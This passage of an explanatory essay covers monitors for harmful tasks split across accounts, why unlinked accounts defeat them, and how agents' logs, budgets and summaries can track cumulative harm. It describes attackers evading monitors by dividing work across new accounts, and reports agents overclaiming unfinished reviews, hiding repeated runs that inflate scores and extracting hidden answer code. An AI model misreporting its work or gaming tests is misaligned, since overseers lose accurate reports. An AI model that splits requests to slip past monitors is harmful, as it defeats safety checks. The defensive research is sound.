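The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. In one comparison at the higher traffic level, attackers completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor.

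Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't isolate this effect, because the false-alarm rates at the two levels of traffic also differ. The advantage probably narrows because, with more traffic, more harmless requests resemble parts of an attack and end up in the same groups. A real service may also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At a ratio of 10,000 to one, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt 147 harmless conversations for every harmful one that took place.

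Six people who could see all of the monitor's scores and groups then spent two months attacking it, making over 100,000 attempts. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous old entries caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by letting the monitor draw on several related groups at once and showing the final model only the most suspicious entries.

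The exercise also showed, unexpectedly, that the monitor became more likely to catch people the longer they tried to talk a model out of its rules, because they tend to reuse similar attempts in new sessions, even after switching accounts. Brown and colleagues still don't consider the problem solved, because an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the parts can complete some of a task.

### When similar requests have different purposes

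Similar wording is an imperfect sign of a shared purpose. The robot builder's questions about batteries and motors share few words, while two strangers may ask almost the same question about batteries. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to find past requests that serve the same goal, even if they concern different subjects.

The related requests helped a second model detect harmful tasks. In one set of tests, it detected 50% of them when it was given the new request and one related request, and 77% when it was given five. In both cases, more than 90% of the tasks it flagged were harmful.

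To test the search in heavy traffic, Liao and colleagues added 50,000 real user requests. The top result still came from the right task about 96% of the time. Look-alike requests lowered accuracy far more than this unrelated traffic did. When the researchers then added 24 competing tasks and, for each search, five requests that looked similar but had different goals, the figure fell to 77%. For requests from harmful tasks, it was 51% to 62%, depending on the search model.

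A monitor that confuses similar requests can also wrongly flag a harmless person by combining their request with unrelated ones. Liao and colleagues present their method as a way to choose cases for review, partly for this reason and partly because a searchable history of people's requests reduces their privacy.

### Two worlds that look the same

A better search can distinguish requests that look alike only if something in them reveals their purpose. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that requests sometimes contain no such information.

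Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces of help, and three accounts each ask for a different one. In one case, the accounts all belong to the same person, who combines the answers. In another, they belong to three strangers, who each want one piece for an ordinary reason and never share it. The account details and the wording, order and timing of the requests are identical in both cases.

A monitor that reads everything available to the service receives the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions. If it makes some decisions at random, we can assume the random draws come out the same in both. It can therefore stop the attacker in one world only if it refuses at least one of the three strangers in the other.

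A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because anything it can infer from the requests is the same in both worlds. Examining the answers before sending them doesn't reveal the difference either. The missing information is who will combine the answers, and they are combined outside the service.

The argument applies only when nothing visible connects the accounts, so monitors can still catch some attackers. Real attackers are often less careful, and Brown and colleagues' monitor works by finding the similarities they leave behind. The proof shows that when an attacker leaves none, the service has to choose between letting attacks through and refusing harmless users.

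### The price of stopping every attack

Sun and colleagues calculate the terms of that choice for an attacker who asks for each piece once. They assume that the attacker's request is indistinguishable from harmless requests for the same piece. With the best possible defence, the attacker's chance of completing the least protected task is:

attack success = 1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D

The service can stop a task by refusing just one of its pieces, so it should choose the piece that the fewest harmless users want. D is the total number of harmless requests for those pieces across all the tasks the service is trying to prevent. B is the average number of harmless requests the service refuses during one attack.

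Suppose a harmful task requires three pieces, A, B and C, and harmless users send 40 requests for A, 25 for B and 10 for C. The service can always stop the attack by refusing everyone who asks for C, which blocks 10 harmless requests, fewer than refusing A or B would. If it is willing to refuse only one harmless request on average, it can refuse everyone who asks for C with a probability of 10%, and otherwise allow them all. The attacker then succeeds 90% of the time.

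This defence uses no record of past requests. When nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones, a rule with no memory works as well as one that uses a complete log of every account's requests. The log helps only when there is some way to tell which requests belong together.

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 pieces in all, or about four each. If there is one harmless request for each piece, D is 91, because the service has to refuse one harmless request per task to stop every attack. That is about 25% of the 365 harmless requests. If the service refuses only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attacks succeed 96% of the time. Among the 11,393 harmless requests in the main tests, some pieces had fewer matches than others, so stopping every attack meant refusing only 17.5% of harmless requests.

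These percentages cover only harmless requests that match a piece of a harmful task. If one harmless request in 1,000 matches, refusing a quarter of those affects one harmless request in 4,000. This could easily be worth it for a few extremely dangerous tasks, for the same reason that Anthropic's constitution recommends refusing some requests no matter who makes them. But the same people would be refused repeatedly, such as security staff who need that help for their work. More harmless requests would also be refused as the service tries to prevent more tasks, because more ordinary requests would match a piece of one of them.

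### Understanding the requests is not enough

Sun and colleagues also tested eight practical monitors. Most of their scoring methods distinguished requests for a piece of a harmful task from unrelated requests well, scoring 0.97 to 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. The monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1% of matching harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within those limits, the best monitor in the main test still let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

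To find out whether better understanding would help, Sun and colleagues gave a monitor a perfect list of which piece each request supplied. They also calculated the result for an imaginary monitor that knew who would combine the answers:

| What the monitor keeps or knows | Attacks that succeed | Matching harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| One perfect record for all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
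| Who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account can't connect an attacker's requests if each comes from a new account. If it keeps one record for everyone, it treats strangers' requests as if they came from one person and refuses many of them. Banks have to add deposits together only when they know the deposits are by or for the same person. This avoids combining strangers' deposits, but someone can still split deposits across accounts that the bank doesn't know are connected.

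A monitor that keeps a single record must also decide on each request before seeing the ones that follow. On one set of harmless requests, it refused 22.35%, whereas choosing the refusals with hindsight would have required only 17.12%. A monitor working in real time therefore refuses more requests than necessary, even with perfect understanding and unlimited memory.

These results help explain why monitors can do well in one test and badly in another. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier monitor, built by some of the same researchers, that uses no account data. It recognised over 76% of harmful aims, with false alarms on less than 0.2% of harmless requests. In the newer test, the setting that met both limits blocked no attacks, and other settings refused 43% to 63% of unrelated harmless requests.

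The original test drew its harmless requests from general collections of instructions, while the newer one included many that asked for exactly the same help as an attack. The newer test also used a different kind of task from those TwinGate was trained on, so these look-alike requests may not explain the whole decline.

A monitor based on Brown and colleagues' design also blocked almost nothing within the limits. This is weaker evidence against their system because the tested version used a very small language model to make its judgements. The perfect records don't have this weakness, and they show that a better language model alone wouldn't solve the problem.

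### Linking accounts, charging for them and controlling answers

The most direct solution is to link requests reliably to their sender, and real attackers' requests can often be partly linked. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, and a typical request looked harmless.

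Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the pattern was clear when variations of one request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked accounts by their IP addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services.

Investigators can compare many requests in a campaign of that size, but a task split into four pieces may give them only four. Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on the types of account that the companies had most often exploited. Checking everyone's identity would make it even easier to link requests reliably, but it would further reduce privacy.

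Another approach is to make new identities hard to obtain, so that an unfamiliar account is a sign of a possible attack. In Sun and colleagues' most favourable case, all the harmless requests for a piece come from one familiar account, and the attacker uses a new one. The service can choose one piece of each task and refuse the first request for it from any new account. This stops every attack and refuses only 0.8% of matching harmless requests, compared with 17.5% if every harmless user is new too. The advantage soon disappears if attackers can try again after a refusal. When the service can refuse at most 1% of matching harmless requests, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

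Charging for each account would make new identities and repeated attempts more expensive. At $50 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million. But an attacker who needed only four would pay $200, which wouldn't deter a government, and the $50 charge might exclude a student who wanted an account for ordinary work. Charging therefore seems more useful against large campaigns than against small ones with a valuable target.

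A service can also control how people use its answers. If an agent's tools run on the service's computers, the service could require proof that a system's owner has agreed before the agent tests it for weaknesses. Attackers who had to use these tools would need permission from each of their thirty targets, however they divided the work, and the service wouldn't have to keep a record of their earlier requests. But this works only when the harm requires an action that the service can block. If an answer is useful as text, the service can't control what people do with it after they read it.

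## Who should keep the account, and can an agent's own record be trusted?

The tool layer, the software that carries out an agent's actions, is a natural place to keep a running account because it can record each action as well as block it. The agent could also keep the account itself, or an outside body could do it, such as the model's provider, a bank or an auditor. At the online shop, the assistant could note each refund, the payment software could add them up, or the shop's bank could track the outgoing payments.

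| Keeper | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own reasons and everything in its context window | Earlier sessions, other copies, and anything a summary left out | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads |
| The tool layer | Every action that passes through it, from every copy | Reasons, harm done by words alone, and actions taken by another route | Whoever runs it, and the agent if it can reach the files |
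| An outside body | Activity across many customers or accounts | Most of what happens on a customer's own systems | Its own staff |

The shop's payment software would count the refunds from all twenty copies of the assistant, but it would have no record of what the customers had said. The model's provider could read the complaints and compare them across accounts, as the monitors for split-up requests do, but it might not know whether a payment went through. The agent is the easiest choice to keep the account, because it is already there and has information about the purpose of its actions. The reliability of its account depends on how accurately agents describe their own work.

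### What agents leave out of their reports

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with logs of what they did. Across 5,115 sessions, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most of this omission is a normal result of summarizing, but nobody could work out a total from four claims. The amount a report left out was also a poor warning sign, because reports on sessions that needed human correction omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more.

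False claims are more serious than omissions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete. The claims of a full review contradicted what was in the agent's context window, so a better memory wouldn't have prevented them.

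A report can also be wrong when every step in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the person who asked for it never got it. Of the unfaithful claims classified in the paper, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

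Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a case where the missing fact was the number of training runs. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way to train AI models. When they struggled, both repeated almost identical training runs, which lets chance make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will average about 1.9 points above the mean, even if the method does nothing.

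Each of those runs was fine on its own, but readers can't discount the best score without knowing how many there were. The log contained that number, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The transcripts showed that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye aren't sure how far this was deliberate cheating.

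An agent that misreports its work might also alter a record it has access to. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. This is a good reason to keep the account somewhere the agent can't write to, although it isn't evidence that the model would falsify an account.

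### Budgets an agent can see

Someone else could keep the total and show it to the agent. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, using limits on computing, such as the number of steps an agent could take. At every turn, software subtracted what the latest action had used and showed the agent what remained, so the agent had no arithmetic to do.

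Seeing the number wasn't enough to keep the agents within budget. With a budget of 36 steps, two small models solved 37% and 19% of their tasks within the limit. When the budget was in tokens, the words and word-pieces a model generates, the larger model stayed within it in fewer than half of its runs. Further training with a penalty for going over budget helped a lot, and the agents also kept to budgets they hadn't seen in training, though no version stayed within every budget.

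Stronger models also misjudge what they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading models to estimate at each step how much more of their budget they would use. In all twenty combinations of model and task, they guessed too low more often than too high. When they had used 60% of the budget in runs that would eventually fail, they still mostly expected to succeed.

One of Lin and colleagues' tasks was managing a warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space. They compared the models' estimates with simple extrapolation. For example, if an agent has spent $300 in the first four of twelve turns, extrapolation predicts that it will spend (300 / 4) × 12 − 300 = $600 more. The models' estimates were usually better for storage space, but extrapolation was often just as good for money. Software can therefore often do both the adding up and the forecasting.

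When a budget limits harm, showing it to an agent may encourage the agent to use more of it. Lamb and colleagues' trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had a larger allowance. Users want that from a computing budget, but the shop doesn't want its assistant to treat $45,000 as an amount to give away. The assistant still needs a good reason for each refund, and the payment software should block any refund that would exceed the limit, whatever the assistant decides.

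### What summaries lose

Engineers use the term compaction for when the surrounding software summarises an agent's older history to make room in the context window. *You don't need long context* (2026) explains why compaction must eventually lose information, using the example of an agent that tosses coins and records the results. Recording 1,000 tosses in order takes 1,000 bits, so a summary of fixed size will run out of room as the tosses continue. But the number of heads in 1,000 tosses fits in 10 bits. A counter can therefore survive any number of summaries, provided something copies it each time.

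The limit also has to survive when the agent's history is compacted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, a long series of ordinary tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. For a rule against purchases above $100, the rate rose by 43 percentage points.

The models broke the rule 38% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when a judge found it still there. Chen fixed this by copying the rule back in after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. The summaries in the main test were very short, so its 30% violation rate is probably too high for settings that compress less. In a separate comparison, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones.

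In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in long programming tasks. In one task with three rules against cheating, an average of about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

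More frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows. An agent can reread its own files to see what it has built, but the rules may exist only in the conversation. A developer who watches only the scores could therefore miss that compaction has removed a safety limit.

Summaries can also add errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that they sometimes changed the meaning of a constraint or described a partial result as complete. It proposes checking each summary entry against the original history and removing any that lack support. That requires someone to keep the original, so a summary is a poor substitute for a log.

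### Judging an action with its history

A log is useful only if someone or something works out what it implies for the next action. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, such as copying a draft advert to an outside marketing platform. The action is fine in one task but breaks a rule in the other because of something that happened earlier, such as the agent putting confidential prices in the draft.

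A checker that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. An auditor that first worked out the current state of the task, including what data the draft contained and who had approved it, caught 96%. The auditor also wrongly flagged 6% of the matching harmless cases. The checker caught so few partly because Cong and colleagues chose violations that nobody could see in any single action. The auditor also had approval records and data labels that the checker lacked, so its advantage didn't come from the history alone.

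A rule-based checker that could read all the earlier steps but didn't use them to work out the state left 92% of the violations in place. At the shop, this would be like giving someone a list of 1,500 refunds and asking only whether the next one looks reasonable.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at a real online retailer. The agent completed 92% of its tasks, and only 8% ended in a visible violation. But the auditor found that many of the agent's proposed actions would have broken a rule, given what had happened earlier. Auditing each action typically took 0.4 seconds and cost about $0.0028. At that price, the shop could check 400 refunds a day for $1.12.

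### Checking the record against the world

Even a complete log of an agent's actions can omit their effects. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compares three AI judges that used the same model and the same definitions of harm. The first read the agent's actions and final message. The second saw neither but had read-only access to the files, accounts and settings the agent left behind, and the third had both kinds of evidence.

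The first two judges both gave a verdict on 127 real harms in the tests. Both caught 66 of them, only the judge that inspected the world caught another 33, only the judge that read the record caught another 10, and both missed 18. Overall, the judge that read the record caught 60% of the harms, the judge that inspected the world caught 78%, and at least one of the two caught 86%.

| Where the agent worked | Record | World | Either of the two | One judge given both |
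|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files on a computer | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Web browser | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| General desktop tasks | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The judges missed different harms because some harmful actions look routine in the log and others leave no trace in the world. Setia and colleagues give the example of an agent that emails a document to the right group, but the group includes someone outside the company. The log shows an ordinary email, and only the membership list reveals the leak. In other cases, the agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing, so only the record showed it. The judge that inspected the world also missed a deletion, because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. It needed a baseline, such as a list of the files that existed before the agent started.

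The judge with both kinds of evidence did worse than the two separate judges combined. In the desktop tests, it used its tools 12.6 times per case on average, while the judge without the record used them 24.1 times. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5. Both judges had the same budget, so the one with the record seems to have done less checking of its own because it already had an account of events. The gaps in the first two rows of the table are only one or two cases, so the drop in tool use is stronger evidence than the scores.

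The wording of a task may also have misled the judge that read the record. It caught four of six harms, but only one when the instructions presented the same actions, with the same results, as authorised. Six cases are too few to be sure of this. The judge that inspected the world caught all six with either wording.

Using two separate judges raises more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop tasks, the record judge alone raised six and the pair raised 15. Inspecting the world is also too slow and expensive to do after every action. The shop could instead compare its refund log with its bank statement each night and ask a person to look at any disagreement. This kind of reconciliation exposed the parking meter thefts in Buffalo. Setia and colleagues studied single security failures, not slow losses, but inspection may work even better for slow losses because the damage is at its largest when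 someone looks.

### What to write down

All this suggests dividing the work. The tool layer writes the log and calculates the totals, the agent sees the remaining budget, and someone outside occasionally checks the log against the world. An entry for one of the shop's refunds could look like this:

| Item | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund on order 5521, Tuesday 14:05 | Shows what happened and when |
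| Affected parties | The shop and customer 308 | Reveals repeated claims |
| Estimated effect | $30 | Updates the total |
| Authority and evidence | Rule allowing refunds up to $50; customer reported a late parcel | Shows why the refund seemed justified |
| Reversible? | Until the bank pays on Thursday | Shows how urgent a correction is |
| How to undo it | Cancel payment 77120 | Lets someone act quickly |

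In their survey of agent memory, Ding and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's outside commitments, such as a purchase, back to the stored permission that led to them. The row on authority follows from this argument. It lets the shop find every refund that relied on its $50 rule if the shop discovers that the rule was a mistake.

Hu and colleagues add that responsibility depends on what each party knew, or should have known, before the harm occurred. A record of the evidence available at the time protects an agent or its operator from blame for a refund made in good faith that later turns out to be fraudulent. Hu and colleagues also want such records to be available while the agent is running, so that people can use them to stop a loss and not only to explain it afterwards.

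The log should be append-only, so the software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If the shop learns that customer 308's parcel did arrive on time, it adds a correction instead of editing the refund entry. One common safeguard is to give each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code. If an outside body keeps a copy of the latest code each day, it can detect such a change without seeing any customer's details.

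A log like this works best when each tool does one specific thing. If an agent can run its own programs, an entry might read "ran a script" when the script deleted 1,000 files. The effect of advice is also hard to estimate, because the tool layer records what the agent wrote but not what the reader did next. In these cases, the entry can give a range or leave the effect blank, which is more honest than recording zero.

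### Undoing the harm

An account can help repair harm as well as limit it. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a test of 50 tasks in which an agent has already caused harm and has to put it right. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of employees' details in a public chat channel. A good recovery is to delete the message, check who still has access, post the file in the right channel and tell the people affected.

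Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans. People tended to prefer quick plans that dealt narrowly with the problem over more thorough or long-term ones, but they often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small model trained on these choices then picked the best of ten plans for each task. People preferred the resulting recoveries to those of the same agent without this help about 67% of the time.

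A quick, narrow fix may suit a single accident better than a cumulative harm. Cancelling yesterday's refunds doesn't help much if the assistant keeps approving the same complaints today. Cancelling all 1,500 refunds the assistant grants before it reaches its limit in the bad month would also be unfair, because about 150 of them are ordinary ones it would have granted anyway. The log lets the shop separate these from the rest, at least roughly, and send the doubtful ones to a person.

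BackBench starts after someone has noticed the harm, and noticing is often the hardest part when losses are small. Li and colleagues also accept that some damage is permanent. The record should therefore show which actions can't be undone, so that the tool layer can ask for approval before the agent takes them.

### Does a memory help an agent pursue its own aims?

One objection is that memory makes an agent more capable of doing harm. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can't easily carry out a plan of its own over several weeks. With a lasting record, it could leave itself instructions, learn which actions people check, and continue where it stopped.

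Ding and colleagues describe ways stored information can cause trouble later. A saved password may still work long after the user meant to withdraw access, and after a method succeeds once, an agent may repeat it in a situation where it no longer fits. The stored information carries a problem from one occasion to the next, as Grok 4.7's note about hiding duplicate shipments did, although none of these examples involves a secret long-term plan.

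The best reply is that an agent can read a total without writing its own record. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a small module that shows an agent, at every round, how much of each tool's budget it has used and how much is left, so the agent doesn't have to write anything. The shop's total in whole dollars, from zero to $45,000, fits in 16 bits, about as much as two letters. An agent could try to send itself a signal by choosing the size of its refunds, but it couldn't fit much of a plan into the total.

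The agent may also need to see a few yes-or-no entries to avoid harmful combinations of actions. The full log can stay in the tool layer, where a manager can read it but the agent can't.

This answers the objection to a running account, but not the wider worry about memory. Many agents need notes for their ordinary work, as the café's agent did when it lost track of its orders, and those notes carry the same risks whether or not anyone keeps a total. But if the log were hidden from the shop's assistant, it couldn't see that a customer had already claimed a refund three times that month. The shop could let it look up a customer's refunds when that customer complains, without letting it browse the rest or change any of them.

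## What does the account cost in privacy, and how little can it hold?

A memory that lets an agent recognise when harmless steps add up to harm can also let it combine harmless facts into private information. Suppose someone asks an agent to note the date of an appointment, and in another session mentions the programme code they used to book it. Later the agent reads a public directory that lists the code as counselling at a particular clinic. None of these facts is sensitive by itself, but together they reveal that this person will be at that clinic for counselling on that day.

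*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a test built from 288 invented histories of this kind. Each history implies a secret that no single session reveals, and ends with an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret. The researchers fed the sessions to six memory systems, which wrote their own notes and later retrieved up to five of them for a language model to use. They counted a secret as disclosed if at least two of the model's three attempts stated the person, the service, the place and the date.

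When given notes, the model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. With the full history it did so in 22.9% of cases, and with no history it never did. The notes were safer partly because they left things out. One system passed on the service, the place and the date together in only 60% of trials. But notes can also make a secret easier to state. With one system, the model disclosed 15 secrets that it had not disclosed when given the full history.

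Giving the model all the notes instead of five raised the range to 6.6% to 17.7%. That setup may be closer to ordinary use, since *PersistBench* (2026) reports that many deployed assistants put everything they have stored about a user into each new session.

Yang and colleagues then tested how much the links between notes matter. Where several notes shared a name or code, they replaced it with a different label in each place, and they looked at the 207 cases in which the service, place and date were all still visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. With the full history, presented as separate items, it fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. The facts were the same, but it was harder for the model to connect them to one person. A monitor that looks for split-up tasks needs the same kind of links, so removing them protects users' privacy but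 also helps attackers avoid detection.

Another remedy, telling the model to protect privacy, roughly halved disclosure with one memory system but hardly changed it with the other (13.9% to 13.2%). Masking personal details in the notes stopped every disclosure, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 20% to 5% with one system and from 18% to 7% with the other. Having a second model check each reply before it was sent stopped nearly all disclosures without this drop in completed tasks. That check limits what the agent tells people, but it leaves the stored notes unchanged.

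These percentages are a weak guide to how often real assistants give secrets away, because the cases are synthetic and the main results come from one small model that completed at most a fifth of the tasks from its notes. Across twelve settings of seven models, disclosure from retrieved notes ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%. People can also extract stored memories deliberately. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovered nearly all the memories its test agents drew on.

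### What data-protection law allows

In the European Union, anyone who keeps a record about identifiable people must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Two rules in Article 5 bear on a running account. Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Storage limitation lets an organisation keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires.

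*Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says that an organisation should use personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. If the online shop only wants to keep refunds below $45,000 a month, a total is enough, and a permanent list of customers' complaints would be hard to justify. If it also wants to catch one customer claiming under eight names, it needs some record of individual claims. The shop therefore has to decide what harm it is looking for before it decides what to store.

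Article 5 doesn't specify how many days data may be kept. It also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult without any records, so deleting everything isn't safe either.

Several regulators published advice on agents' memories in 2026. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data-protection agency (AEPD), is the most detailed. It recommends storing the minimum an agent needs, setting strict retention periods for each category of data, and dividing the memory by purpose, by case and by user. For example, an agent given a password for one task should not be able to retrieve it when a different task requires a password. Dividing the memory also makes it harder for an agent to combine notes in the way MemJoin tests.

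AEPD warns that logs, which let an organisation check what its agent did, can also turn into close surveillance of the people who use the agent. As a compromise, it suggests that parts serving many purposes at once, such as the language model, record each request's origin and type but not its content, which would go into a separate log for the purpose concerned. In October 2026 the agency also urged users to review their agents' memory and history, and not to give agents permanent authorisations, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

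Other regulators have been more tentative. In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, listed several risks of AI agents, including using more personal information than a task needs and inferring sensitive facts by accident. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO's report isn't formal guidance. In July 2026 the French regulator named persistent memory as a risk in an exploratory note, according to Unless' *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, reports that the Council's draft guidelines from August 2026 list memory functions that keep conversations indefinitely among the risks.

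An agent's record can also cover people who never chose to use the agent. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) warns that people who write to someone who uses an agent probably don't know that the agent may read their messages. The statement is mainly about training AI models on such messages, which several companies have promised not to do. But a log of everything an agent reads raises the same problem.

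AEPD expects designers to let people see, correct and erase their data, but a trustworthy log should be append-only. One way to reconcile these is to identify customers in the log only by a random number and keep their names in a separate file. If the shop deletes customer 308's name, the refund stays in the total and the log doesn't have to change. But an order number or an unusual complaint might still identify the customer. An agent may also have copied a fact into summaries and search indexes, and according to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, no method yet certifies that all such traces are gone.

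The law may become looser. In October 2026, EU member states backed changes to the GDPR that the privacy campaign group noyb, in its statement *AI*, calls "digital expropriation" for the benefit of AI companies.

### How a total can hide the people in it

A running total can expose people even if it contains no names. Suppose an AI agent at a telephone clinic takes one call from each of about a million people and sometimes recommends antibiotics. Each course is reasonable, but too many help bacteria become resistant, so the clinic publishes an updated count of these recommendations after every call. If the count goes from 812 to 813 when Maria's call ends, anyone who knows when she called can tell that the agent recommended antibiotics to her.

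Differential privacy is a guarantee that published figures reveal little about any one entry. It compares two versions of the data, x and x′, which are identical except for one person's entry. For any set of results S that the publishing method M might produce:

Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) is in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε makes it stronger. If ε is 1, changing Maria's entry can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that she got antibiotics could become at most 73% sure after seeing every published figure. If ε is 0.1, the neighbour could become at most 52.5% sure.

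The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. To publish a single total at the end of the year, the clinic can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak and a width set by its scale. Each caller changes the total by at most 1, so the scale has to be 1/ε. With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 courses, which hardly matters in a total of thousands.

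Publishing the count after every call is much harder, because Maria's entry affects every total from her call onwards. If the clinic drew fresh noise for each of a million totals, it would have to divide ε among all of them, and the noise in each total would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 million.

A better way is to add noise to each entry once and sum the noisy entries. Each entry is 0 or 1 and gets Laplace noise with a scale of 1, which has a variance of 2. After 2²⁰ calls (1,048,576), the variances add up to 2²¹, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 1,448.

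### The binary tree method

The clinic can do better still by adding noise to the totals of whole blocks of calls. Andersson and Pagh (2023), in *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation*, describe the standard way to do this, the binary tree method. For eight callers, the blocks look like this:

| Block size | Blocks of callers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
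| 2 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–8 |
| 8 | 1–8 |

The program counts the antibiotics in each block of callers and adds noise to that count once. To publish the total after seven calls, it adds the noisy counts for callers 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the total includes three pieces of noise instead of seven. Any running total can be built from a few blocks this way, just as 7 is 4 + 2 + 1.

The drawback is that each caller now belongs to several blocks. Caller 6, for example, is in blocks 6, 5–6, 5–8 and 1–8. Changing that caller's entry could change four counts, so the program has to divide ε by four and add more noise to each block's count.

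With 2²⁰ callers, the block sizes run from 1 to 2²⁰, which makes 21 sizes. Each caller is in 21 blocks, so each block gets 1/21 of ε. If ε is 1, the noise in each block has a scale of 21 and a standard deviation of 21 × √2, or about 30. No running total needs more than 20 blocks, so the standard deviation of a published count is at most:

21 × √2 × √20 ≈ 133

This is less than a tenth of the 1,448 that results from adding noise to every entry. The difference grows with the number of callers, although for a short series the simpler method is just as good:

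| Callers | Noise added to every entry | Binary tree, at most |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousand (2¹⁰) | 45 | 49 |
| About a million (2²⁰) | 1,448 | 133 |
| About a billion (2³⁰) | 46,341 | 240 |

The program can also discard small blocks once it no longer needs them, so it only has to store a few dozen numbers for a million callers. But the privacy guarantee covers only the published figures. Someone who broke into the program could see exact counts for the blocks still in progress, and the smallest of those may contain a single caller.

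Andersson and Pagh place callers only at positions in the tree that belong to the same number of relevant blocks. This keeps the noise level the same at every step and halves it for long series, without using much more memory. Another method in their comparison reduces the noise to less than a quarter of the standard level, but its memory grows in proportion to the number of callers. The extra accuracy may not justify that memory for a record that is supposed to hold as little as possible.

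### Which limits a noisy count can enforce

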